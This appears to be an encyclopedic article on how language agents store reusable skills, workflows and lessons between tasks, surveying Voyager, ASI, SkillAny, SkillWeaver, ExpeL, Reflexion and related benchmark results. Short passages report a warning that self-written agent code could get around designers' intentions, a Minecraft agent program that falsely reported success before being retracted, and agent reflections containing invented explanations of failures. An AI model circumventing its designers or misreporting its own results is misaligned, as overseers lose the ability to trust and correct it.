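# Skill libraries and stored experience as self-knowledge in language agents

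## Language agents and what they can keep between tasks

A language agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats until the task ends. The task might be filling in a form on a website, fixing a bug or collecting iron in a video game. The model on its own, without added notes or stored procedures, is the base model. Ordinary software around it turns the state of the website or game into text and carries out the commands the model writes. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this feedback loop with an environment to distinguish an agent from a model that takes in text and returns text. In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) express a similar idea as a formula, Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness),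 where the harness is the surrounding software with its tools, memory and skills.

Some agents also keep what they learn on one task for use on later ones. They store a program that worked, or a written list of steps, in a file or database outside the model and look it up when a similar task comes along. A skill library is a collection of such procedures that an agent can search and load. Research on these libraries is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of libraries that change over time, gathered 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, and 103 of them dated from that year. Skill libraries are attractive mainly because an agent with one doesn't have to work out the same procedure twice. But a list of procedures that an agent has mastered also looks much like a description of what the agent can do, and an agent that could use such a list to identify its own abilities would have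 a modest kind of self-knowledge.

### Why each episode starts from nothing

Minecraft, a video game in which players gather blocks and turn them into tools, supplies a small example. Players need a pickaxe to mine stone, and according to *Taking Inventory*, a series on the game's official site, it is often the first tool they make, out of two sticks and three pieces of wood. A stone pickaxe takes two sticks and three blocks of cobblestone by the recipe in the Minecraft Wiki, and cobblestone comes from mining stone. So, barring a lucky find in a chest, an agent that starts with empty hands has to make the wooden pickaxe before the stone one. Suppose that a language agent has done both. (The model for it is the agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built, which stored each program that worked.)

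An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to end. The agent's attempts at the wooden pickaxe and the stone pickaxe are two separate episodes. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did during an episode. In *SkillAny*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) write it as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, starting with observation $o_1$, action $a_1$ and observation $o_2$, and continuing for $H$ steps, with one more observation at the end. For the wooden pickaxe, $o_1$ might be "forest nearby, inventory empty", $a_1$ might be the command to chop a log, and the last observation might be an inventory with the pickaxe in it.

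When the second episode begins, the base model retains nothing from the first, because running the model doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless" because nothing carries over from one call to the next. Within an episode, the surrounding software compensates by giving the model the trajectory so far at every step. When the episode ends and the software discards that text, the experience is lost. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes engineers at the AI company Anthropic describing the same difficulty in long coding projects, where "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

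The base model may still contain a lot of information about Minecraft, and its training text probably included the pickaxe recipe many times. But it has no record that this particular agent tried the recipe on Tuesday, skipped the step of turning logs into planks, and succeeded on the third attempt.

### Weights, context and external store

A lesson from an episode could go in three places. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in agents and brains, calls them parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once) and explicit external memory (a store separate from the network).

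Putting the lesson into the weights requires further training. The agent can then use the knowledge quickly, because it looks nothing up, and the knowledge tends to generalise across tasks. However, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), knowledge in weights is hard to update selectively, combine and govern. An engineer cannot, for example, open the weights and edit one wrong step in the agent's way of making sticks. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports another weakness, which bears more directly on self-knowledge. In its experiments, which concerned facts about a user rather than procedures, memory trained into the weights faded as the facts aged, and the model could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. A text store did better on both counts.

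The context window is the easiest place to put a lesson, but it is poorly suited to long-term storage because it has limited room and models attend unevenly to its different parts. *AI Meets Brain* therefore recommends it for immediate instructions and not as a lasting knowledge base. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) predicts that an agent relying on ever longer context alone will still hit a bottleneck on long tasks.

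That leaves the external store, such as a folder of files or a database. The agent writes to it after an episode and copies the relevant parts back into its context later. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the arrangement a compact form, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$y \sim f_\theta\big(x \oplus \psi(\mathcal{M}, q)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the output at one step, drawn from the base model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. The term $x$ contains the current observation and anything else the agent is tracking. The store is $\mathcal{M}$, the query is $q$, and $\psi$ is what the search retrieves. The sign $\oplus$ joins $x$ and $\psi$, usually by concatenating their text. The process doesn't change $\theta$. The store can affect behaviour only through $\psi$, so even an excellent pickaxe program doesn't help the agent at a step where the search fails to retrieve it.

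*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent's notes are no substitute for a change in its weights. It points out that an agent that saves programs still relies on the same frozen base model whenever it has to combine them in a new way. It is less clear how much this limits an agent whose notes are programs, because running a saved program lets the agent do in one call what earlier took a string of trials. Experiments would have to show whether the gain extends beyond the tasks on which the agent learned.

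### Memory types from cognitive science

Sumers and colleagues proposed a finer division. Their framework, CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), takes its four kinds of memory from older work on computer models of the mind:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, such as its goal and its latest observation.
- Episodic memory holds past experience, such as the trajectory of the day the agent made its first pickaxe.
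- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself, for instance that stone lies under the grass.
- Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Part of it is implicit, in the weights of the base model, and part is explicit, in code that the agent can run.

In this scheme, a skill library belongs to the explicit part of procedural memory, while facts about the agent itself belong to semantic memory. A program for making a pickaxe would therefore be stored separately from the knowledge that the agent can make one. Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent write to its own procedural memory is much riskier than letting it write down facts or episodes, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions.

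The boundaries between the four types of memory are not sharp. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. This produces semantic memory according to Sumers and colleagues, but operates on episodic memory according to *Procedural Graphs* (2026). *Procedural Graphs* also states that procedural memory has received the least explicit treatment of the four, with procedures either implicit in the model's weights or scattered across prompts, skill libraries and scripts.

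CoALA borrowed from cognitive architectures that have long used explicit procedures, above all Soar, which was designed for general AI agents, and ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human behaviour. Both store a procedure as rules with a condition and an action. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 example, a thermostat has a rule that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains how both architectures also write new rules from their own experience. ACT-R merges two rules that fire one after the other into a single rule, whose rating starts low and rises with repetition. When Soar has no rule for choosing the next step, it opens a subproblem, works out an answer, and compiles the reasoning into a new rule so that it does not get stuck there again.

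In Laird's comparison, Soar and ACT-R both keep a number for each procedure, its utility, which reflects how much reward the procedure has brought in the past. Both architectures use this number in choosing what to do, but the agent's own rules cannot access it. Laird describes a "wall" between what the agent can reason about and the statistics that the architecture keeps on it. An agent could thus favour its reliable procedures without being able to consult their track record. A skill library in plain text or code has no such wall, at least in principle, since the base model can read whatever someone has put there. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with dozens of recent agents and found that similar mechanisms had often arisen independently, with no documented borrowing, so skill libraries should not be seen as direct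 descendants of these systems.

### What a skill library is, formally

In the simplest formal picture, which the SkillAny paper calls online skill learning, tasks $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_N$ arrive in order and the library $\mathcal{S}_0$ starts out empty. The agent attempts task $g_i$ with the library $\mathcal{S}_{i-1}$ that it has built up so far, and the attempt leaves a trajectory $\mathcal{T}_i$. A second model, the evaluator, reads the trajectory and gives a verdict $\hat{y}_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An update function $U$ then extracts new skills, possibly none, and adds them to the library:

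$$\Delta\mathcal{S}_i = U(g_i, \mathcal{T}_i, \hat{y}_i), \qquad \mathcal{S}_i = \mathcal{S}_{i-1} \cup \Delta\mathcal{S}_i.$$

For the Minecraft agent, $\mathcal{S}_1$ contains a skill for the wooden pickaxe, and $\mathcal{S}_2$ contains that skill and one for the stone pickaxe. The agent can use a new skill only on later tasks. It aims to succeed on as many tasks in the sequence as possible. The researchers count successes using the true outcome $y_i$, which the agent never sees, so its library depends on the evaluator's judgment. Li and colleagues extract skills only from episodes that the evaluator passed.

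The union sign makes this library one that can only grow. Li's survey uses a more general rule,

$$\mathcal{L}_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{L}_t, \tau_t, r_t),$$

in which $\mathcal{T}$ now stands for the update and not for a trajectory, $\tau_t$ is the event that sets the update off (a failure, say, or a timer) and $r_t$ is the signal that guides it, such as a reward or a written critique. Adding a skill is one of ten operations that the rule allows. Others refine a skill, merge two that overlap, split one up or prune it. If the Minecraft agent found that its two programs shared the same steps for making sticks, it could move those steps into a third skill and have both programs call it.

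The survey also describes the parts of a single skill, using a description that goes back to 1999 work on reinforcement learning. A skill has a condition under which it is relevant, a body that does the work, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent or another skill can call it. For the wooden pickaxe, the relevance condition might be "no pickaxe yet, trees in reach", the body might be the program itself, the stopping condition might be "pickaxe in inventory or time used up", and the interface might be a name with its inputs. Many actual libraries specify the body and the name carefully but leave the rest vague.

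### Six things that go by the name of skill

Researchers use the word "skill" for quite different objects. Li distinguishes six:

| Sense of "skill" | What the agent keeps | In the pickaxe example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Code that the agent can run, test and edit | A function that gathers wood and crafts the tool |
| Written lesson | A short piece of advice or a list of steps | "Turn logs into planks before making sticks" |
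| SKILL.md package | A folder with a short description, full instructions and optional scripts | A toolmaking folder with recipes and a helper script |
| Trained adapter | A change to the weights, made by training | Extra weights tuned on successful pickaxe episodes |
| Memory trace | The record of a past episode | The log of the first success |
| Capability label | A declared role or ability | The tag "toolmaker" |

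The survey counts the first four as skills by default and treats memory traces and capability labels as borderline. Because a narrower meaning better suits the question of self-knowledge, "skill" from here on means a reusable procedure stored outside the weights, as code or text. This includes programs, SKILL.md packages and written procedures, but excludes trained adapters, which an agent cannot open and read. An insight is a general lesson in words, such as "check the inventory before crafting anything", that a person or model has distilled from one or more trajectories.

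Capability labels also fall outside the definition. Of the six, they come closest to a plain statement of what the agent can do, but Li lists no way to check one, and the tag "toolmaker" includes no procedure that could be run.

Skills also differ from tools in their history, not their form. A tool comes from outside the agent, which only decides when to use it. The same Python function is a skill if the agent proposed it, tested it and may revise it later.

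After its two episodes, the Minecraft agent has two entries in its library. In a desert, the program for the wooden pickaxe may fail for lack of wood. If the agent is asked for gold, it will return without any, because, according to the Minecraft Wiki, gold ore must be mined with an iron, diamond or netherite pickaxe. Could the agent have predicted these problems from its two entries? Would those entries help it make an iron pickaxe, which it has never made?

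## Skills stored as programs

How much an agent could predict from its library depends on what the entries contain. In Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023, each entry is a program that the agent wrote and tested. Voyager reads its position, inventory and surroundings as text instead of seeing the game's screen, and it acts by running JavaScript code through Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. Its main model was OpenAI's GPT-4, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 for smaller writing tasks, and the researchers trained neither model for the game.

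### One cycle of Voyager

Voyager splits its work among several calls to these models, each with its own prompt. In the first call, the automatic curriculum, GPT-4 chooses a task. It receives the agent's current state, lists of the agent's completed and failed tasks, and the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. The prompt requires a next task that is new but not too hard, in a fixed form such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". It excludes building, planting and trading, which are hard to confirm from a text description of the player. If the agent has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, the curriculum might propose "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe". GPT-3.5 then adds general advice on how to do the task.

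In a second call, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt includes the task, the advice, some basic commands that the researchers wrote (one mines a block, another crafts an item) and up to five programs from the library. It also includes instructions to keep the function general and have it check the inventory before using anything, since later functions may call it in other circumstances.

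The game then runs the function, which produces two kinds of feedback. The basic commands report obstacles, such as the agent needing two more planks before it can make sticks, and the code interpreter reports errors. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error message it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

Code can run without errors and still fail at the task, so Voyager calls GPT-4 again as a critic. This call receives the task and the agent's state after the run, and returns a verdict and a critique. Suppose the first version of the pickaxe function leaves the six planks and four sticks untouched. The critique is that the agent had enough materials but didn't craft the pickaxe, and that it should use three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. GPT-4 gets this critique along with the old code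 and the feedback, and tries again. After the second version runs, the inventory contains a wooden pickaxe, three planks and two sticks, and the critic approves. After four rounds without approval, Voyager moves on to another task, but the curriculum can propose the original one again later.

Voyager now stores the function, craftWoodenPickaxe. GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the next task, Voyager computes an embedding of the task's advice and feedback and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time.

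If the next task is to mine cobblestone, the retrieved pickaxe program becomes part of a new one. The function mineCobblestone first looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory and calls craftWoodenPickaxe if there is none. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone, and mines eight blocks. A function for the stone pickaxe could call mineCobblestone in turn, so that a single call would set off the whole chain from trees to stone tools. (The critic's rejection and mineCobblestone are both worked examples from the prompts that Wang and colleagues wrote. They show how the cycle works, not what happened in a particular run.)

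### What an entry contains and what it omits

Each entry in Voyager's library pairs a program with an embedding of its description, which serves as the search key. The entry doesn't record how many rounds the program took, the critic's verdict, or the agent's inventory and surroundings when the program passed. Voyager also doesn't update the entry later with how often the program works or fails.

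Voyager keeps its record of successes and failures in the curriculum, not in the skill library. In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, when a task succeeds, the skill manager stores the code and the curriculum adds the task to its list of completed tasks. When a task fails, the curriculum adds it to a list of failed tasks, and the library stays unchanged. The curriculum's prompt includes both lists, with the second labeled "Failed tasks that are too hard". Wang and colleagues describe the lists as reflecting the agent's progress and its "capabilities frontier".

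No single prompt includes both the task lists and the programs. The curriculum prompt includes the names of tasks. The prompt for writing code includes up to five programs but neither list, so when GPT-4 decides to call craftWoodenPickaxe from a new function, it has no information on whether that program has ever failed. The lists also lack detail, since a task's name, such as "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe", doesn't include the conditions under which the agent completed it.

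The function craftWoodenPlanks, one of the five library entries printed in the appendix, shows why the conditions matter. It turns a log into planks. If the inventory contains no log, the function mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the variable for the type of log stays empty and the crafting step receives no valid item name. As printed, the program works only if the agent already has a log. An attempt that began with one would still have satisfied the critic, and the entry would look no different.

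The critic also sometimes judges a successful attempt to be a failure. Wang and colleagues report that it didn't always count string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. This kind of mistake keeps a working program out of the library and puts an achievable task on the list of failures.

### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of running GPT-4 as an agent, none of them designed for Minecraft. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds comments on failed attempts, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into subgoals. Each method had three trials of up to 160 prompting iterations (roughly, rounds of asking GPT-4 for code). Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the others. AutoGPT found between 11 and 25 per trial, and ReAct never found more than four.

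Minecraft's tools form a technology tree that runs from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Voyager reached wooden tools after 6 iterations on average, stone after 11 and iron after 21, while AutoGPT needed 92, 94 and 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one trial out of three.

The library explains little of that lead. A version of Voyager without it reached the first three levels in 7, 9 and 29 iterations but never reached the diamond level. Other parts of the system had more effect on the number of items found, which fell by 93% when the researchers replaced the curriculum with a random order of tasks and by 73% when they removed the critic. Without the library, the number of items rose for a while and then levelled off. This is consistent with stored programs helping most with late tasks, which have long chains of prerequisites, but three trials per version are weak evidence.

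In a second test, the researchers put the agent in a newly generated world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't attempted before. They allowed 50 iterations per attempt. The table shows successes out of three attempts, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |
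| Voyager without a library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| AutoGPT alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReAct and Reflexion also failed every task. The paper presents the test as evidence that Voyager generalises where other methods struggle, which is true of those three methods. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without its library, so the library mainly made it faster, saving between 6 and 17 iterations per task.

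The agent did so well without stored programs partly because it had other knowledge to use. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, notes that GPT-4 had already learned the basics of Minecraft in training. This knowledge is part of the model's prior, which is what the model would write about a topic unaided. Voyager would lack this help in a game absent from its base model's training data, as a human player does in an unfamiliar game. The library might be more useful there, but the experiment can't show whether it would be.

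With Voyager's library, AutoGPT went from no successes to four out of twelve, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that other methods can use the library. Voyager succeeded every time with the same programs. The two agents differed in much else, including Voyager's critic, and someone reading only the library could not have predicted that AutoGPT would be the one to fail at filling a bucket with lava.

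### Game agents in 2026

Some later Minecraft agents use skill libraries written by people. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) lists two: ADAM, with 47 programs, and Odyssey, with 183. Such a library records what its programmers thought useful, so it provides no evidence of what the agent has learned.

By October 2026, general coding agents could finish the game without being given a skill library. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) put four agents running on Google's model into a randomly generated world on the Easy setting and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Like Voyager, the agents acted by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Voyager's character kept its inventory when it died, while these agents often had to recover each other's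 belongings.

The four agents had no curriculum, but their general instructions asked them to build reusable tools and to try new ones on short tasks before trusting them. They ended up with 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. One function, which works around a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, appears in 655 programs across all four agents. Faldor and colleagues also describe a program that falsely reported success because a branch of its code sent the success message without checking. The agent that wrote the program retracted the claim two minutes later.

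The way an agent connects to the game still makes a large difference. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four agent systems that could use only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse while the game kept running. None earned full marks on any of the 29 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 30.3 points out of 100 on eight stages of the normal game. When the same model could use tool calls for actions such as mining a block, and the game paused while it thought, it scored 81.0 and completed five of the eight stages. Each figure comes from a single run per task, but the gap is wide. What an agent can reliably do depends on its interface, and a program stored for one interface may be useless with another.

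### Testing a program by running it again

Websites suit stored programs because many tasks share the same routines, such as searching for a product or filling in an address. Researchers often test agents on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on closed copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map service. A program checks whether each task succeeded, but the agent doesn't see the result.

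Voyager stores programs that have already run and produced a result its critic approved. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), the agent first solves a task by clicking and typing, and a model then writes programs based on the trajectory. These programs are untested, so the method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), runs them before adding them to the library.

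Suppose the agent has to count the reviews containing a certain word. It clicks "Marketing", then "All Reviews", searches for the word and reports the answer, 2. If a model judges the episode successful, ASI removes the steps that caused errors and has the model write functions such as open_marketing_reviews. The model also replaces the original clicks in the trajectory with calls to these functions. ASI then deletes any ordinary steps after the last of these calls, so that in the replay the agent has to finish the task itself from wherever the functions have taken it. Otherwise the replay would end by sending the user the recorded answer, 2, and would appear to succeed even if the functions did nothing.

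ASI admits the functions if the new run meets three conditions:

- A model judges that the run solved the task.
- The run called at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a function changed something on the page.

Only functions that the agent called enter the library. New programs met this condition in only 15.6% of cases.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, ASI succeeded on 40.4% of WebArena tasks, against 32.7% for the same agent without skills and 36.3% for Agent Workflow Memory, a method that stores procedures as text. (The abstract's figure of 23.5% is the relative gain over the agent without skills.) Results on the shopping site suggest that the format of the skills wasn't the main cause of the improvement. The agent succeeded on 32.6% of tasks there with untested text procedures, and on 39.0% with tested programs that Wang, Gandhi and colleagues had translated back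 into text. Letting the agent run the skills as programs added only 1.1 points. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of testing, because the tested skills were also first written as code, and skills written as code tended to be shorter and more clearly separated than those written as text.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues also tested skills from closed copies of websites on real ones, with ten queries for each pair of sites. On the website of the retailer Target, the agent could reuse its product search function. Its sorting function no longer worked because it selected from a drop-down menu, while Target opens a sidebar. They reported that the agent often noticed such mismatches and rarely tried the outdated functions. Nothing in the library marked these functions as outdated, so the agent must have inferred this by comparing their code or descriptions with the page.

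SkillAny, discussed in the previous section, checks skills with a second run as ASI does, but stores smaller pieces. Li and colleagues cut each trajectory that a model judged successful into overlapping windows of two to five steps. A model decides which windows contain a reusable routine and writes a description and a function for each. The function then replaces the matching steps in the original trajectory, the trajectory is rerun, and the function enters the library only if the model still judges the result successful. On average, a trajectory yielded 25.4 windows. The model found a reusable routine in 8.8 of them, and 4.3 also passed the rerun.

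ASI and similar methods choose skills from the task's description at the start of an episode. SkillAny chooses again at every step, so the agent can call a skill in the middle of a task when it reaches a page where the skill applies. The score of skill $s_k$ at step $t$ is

$$\text{score}_t(s_k) = \alpha \cos\big(\phi(g), \phi(d_k)\big) + (1-\alpha)\cos\big(\phi(r_t), \phi(d_k)\big),$$

where $g$ is the task, $r_t$ is a summary of the current page, $d_k$ is the skill's description, $\phi$ gives a text's embedding, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the task and the page count equally. SkillAny then narrows the 20 best candidates down to five, avoiding near-duplicates.

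On the 764 WebArena tasks that involve a single site, SkillAny with GPT-4.1 succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the best competing method, 32.9% for ASI and 28.1% without skills. On the shopping site, SkillAny's smaller skills did better than whole-episode programs when the agent received new skills at every step (34.6% against 31.6%), but worse when it received them only once at the start (27.4% against 30.8%). SkillAny also used more computation, taking 1.57 times as long as ASI.

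It did less well on the code-hosting site, where one competing method beat it. Li and colleagues suspect that a routine of a few steps doesn't capture the lasting preconditions that tasks there depend on, such as whether a copy of a project already exists.

ASI and SkillAny use the same base model to act, write the programs and judge the results. A second run catches functions that crash or do nothing, but if the model misinterprets what a task requires, it can approve the same mistake twice. The second run also uses the task the skill came from, so it offers little evidence about how the skill handles other inputs.

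### Practising before the tasks arrive

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) builds its library before users give it any tasks. The agent visits a website and proposes short routines to learn, preferring those that are useful and would save many clicks. It practises each routine until a model judges an attempt successful from the log and screenshots, then turns that attempt into a Python function. After automatic checks for common coding mistakes, the agent runs and debugs the function, using model-generated inputs where needed. The agent does 160 rounds of this practice and testing on each website.

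*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that passing these tests may show only that a function doesn't fail immediately, not that it matches its description.

SkillWeaver's entries contain more than Voyager's. The description inside each function specifies what the page must look like for the function to run and includes a log of earlier uses. A function for identifying pills on Drugs.com, for example, has notes on two successful searches, an error caused by several buttons matching the name "Search", and the change that fixed it. Before a task, a selection step removes functions whose preconditions aren't met. The log is a short text written by the model, not a count of successes and failures, but it lets the agent read some of the skill's history.

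With GPT-4o, the library raised the success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, where people judged the results by hand, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, although it didn't improve on a car website. Some failures came from how the agent used the skills. On a recipe site, it didn't recognise that a search function would help it save a hamburger recipe, and on another task it called the right function with search words that returned nothing.

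Zheng and colleagues then gave the functions that GPT-4o had developed to a weaker agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The weaker agent's success rate rose from 9.2% to 14.1%, although it had done none of the practice. This was still less than half the success rate of GPT-4o with the same functions. The usage logs it inherited described the stronger agent's experience, so they would have been a poor predictor of how often the weaker agent would succeed.

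## Workflows, lessons and skill documents

SkillWeaver's usage logs are short texts attached to programs. Other methods store text alone, such as general lessons, lists of steps or instruction documents. Text can cover things that are hard to program, such as where people tend to keep their frying pans. But it can't run by itself, so a model has to read it, decide whether it applies and act on it.

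### ExpeL and its list of insights

An early method of this kind is ExpeL, short for Experiential Learning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare it to a student who works through practice problems and then takes an exam. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks. After a failure, it writes a comment on what went wrong and tries the task again, up to a fixed number of times. ExpeL keeps the trajectories of both failed and successful attempts.

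GPT-4 then reads the trajectories in small batches. Some batches pair a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, so that GPT-4 can see where the two diverged. Others contain only successes, from different tasks, so that it can look for good habits they share. After each batch it can edit a list of insights, which starts out empty, with four operations:

- Add a new insight, which starts with a count of 2.
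- Edit an insight, for instance to make it more general, which raises its count by 1.
- Upvote an insight that fits the new trajectories, which also raises its count by 1.
- Downvote an insight that contradicts or duplicates another, which lowers its count by 1.

An insight drops off the list when its count falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues included this rule because even a successful trajectory can be a poor example and lead to bad advice.

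In an invented example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the agent has to find a pan. In its failed attempt it opens drawers and cabinets until it runs out of steps, and in its successful one it finds the pan on a stove burner. GPT-4 adds the insight "To find a pan, look on the stove burners first", with a count of 2. The next batch contains a failed and a successful search for a bar of soap, and GPT-4 edits the insight to "When searching for an item, think about where people use it", which raises the count to 3. After a batch of successes in which the agent found a book on a desk and a towel in the bathroom, GPT-4 upvotes the insight, and the count rises to 4. Later GPT-4 downvotes it because another insight gives nearly the same advice, and the count returns to 3.

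ExpeL produced an insight much like this, that an agent looking for an item should "consider its nature and its typical usage." The agent had searched drawers, countertops and cabinets for a pan without the insight, but with it the agent went to the stove burners and found the pan at the first step.

The count measures how often GPT-4 endorsed an insight while reading old trajectories, not how often the agent succeeded after following it. ExpeL doesn't change its list of insights during the final test.

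In that test, the cheaper GPT-3.5 chose the actions, with one attempt per task. Its prompt contained the whole list of insights and the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles, the agent answered 39% correctly, against 28% for the same model using ReAct alone. It completed 59% of ALFWorld's household tasks, against 40% with ReAct alone. Insights alone worked better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%), where success depends on particular sequences of actions.

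The source of the insights also mattered. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the HotpotQA score was 32%, the same as with insights written by people who had studied the agent's mistakes. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-4's greater ability rather than the agent's experience. But the experience did contribute, since insights drawn only from the few worked examples in the standard prompt gave no advantage over ReAct.

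Zhao and colleagues also tested transfer from HotpotQA to FEVER, a dataset where the agent checks whether claims are true. GPT-4 read the HotpotQA insights together with a few solved FEVER examples and condensed them into a paragraph of advice. The agent judged 70% of the claims correctly with this advice, compared with 63% for ReAct. When GPT-4 adapted the insights without seeing any FEVER examples, the score was 65%. The agent uses the same Wikipedia search tool for both datasets, so the new tasks were fairly similar to the old ones. The researchers didn't test advice that GPT-4 had written from the FEVER examples alone, so it's unclear how much the HotpotQA experience added.

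### Lessons for a retry

ExpeL's agent writes comments between attempts, a technique taken from the earlier *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). *Reflexion* gave an agent several tries at the same task and a memory of at most three of these comments, called reflections. On ALFWorld, the agent reset and reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trials, while ReAct without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

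In Reflexion, the agent uses a reflection only when retrying the task that prompted it. ExpeL's insights are meant for new tasks, which the agent attempts only once. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, ExpeL's single attempt did about as well as Reflexion after three retries on HotpotQA (39% and 40%) and better on ALFWorld (59% and 54%). Retrying also requires some sign that the last attempt failed. For HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one, which a deployed agent usually can't do.

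One of ExpeL's experiments raises doubts about how well agents explain their own failures. When GPT-4 received the agent's reflections as well as its trajectories, the resulting insights were worse, and the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations that misled GPT-4.

### Workflows with blanks

Unlike advice to think about where people use an item, a workflow lists the steps of a routine that recurs across tasks, with blanks for the details that vary. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents a web agent that writes its own workflows. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model looks through the trajectory for routines of at least two steps that other tasks might share, and replaces specific values with descriptive names.

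Their example is a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered. Few later tasks will match the whole request, but many will involve searching for a product. Suppose the agent also sorted the results by price. The right-hand column below follows a workflow the method produced for Amazon.

| Step in the trajectory | Step in the workflow |
|---|---|
| Type "dry cat food" into the search box | Type {search-term} into the search box |
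| Click "Go" | Click "Go" |
| Click "Sort by" | Click "Sort by" |
| Choose "Price: low to high" | Choose {sort-option} |
| Add a product to the cart | (left out) |
| Enter the delivery address | (left out) |

The workflow begins with a one-sentence description of its task, searching for a product and sorting the results, and its starting point, Amazon's search results page. An agent looking for the best-rated headphones can follow the same four steps. Longer workflows can build on shorter ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and later extended this into a workflow for getting the place's zip code.

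With GPT-4, the agent succeeded on 35.5% of WebArena tasks. Wang, Mao and colleagues compare this with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows. But BrowserGym also received the HTML code of each page. With only the simplified page descriptions that the new agent used, it succeeded on 15.0%. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts reached 33.0%. Many WebArena tasks are variants of one another, so the researchers also tested the agents on one task from each group of variants. The new agent succeeded on 33.2%, against 20.5% for BrowserGym with the simplified pages.

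The blanks made little difference on WebArena. A version that kept whole trajectories with their original values, removing only duplicates and invalid steps, succeeded on 35.6% of tasks, almost the same share as with blanks, though it needed slightly more steps. The blanks helped on Mind2Web, a benchmark that checks every step of a task against a fixed solution. The agent got 45.1% of steps right with them and 43.4% without, and completed 4.8% of whole tasks instead of 2.0%.

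Workflows could also mislead the agent. On Mind2Web, the agent with workflows picked the right button or field more often than one without them, but was slightly worse at choosing what to do with it (57.3 against 60.6 on the benchmark's measure). Wang, Mao and colleagues think the agent sometimes followed a workflow when a different action was needed, and had trouble recognising when to depart from it.

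### Learning from failed attempts

Like Voyager's library and ASI, Agent Workflow Memory discards every trajectory that its judge labels a failure. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps failures as well as successes. After each task, the agent's base model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model is prompted to explain why a successful attempt worked, or what caused a failed one and how to prevent the same failure. In both cases, the items should be general rather than tied to a particular website or request.

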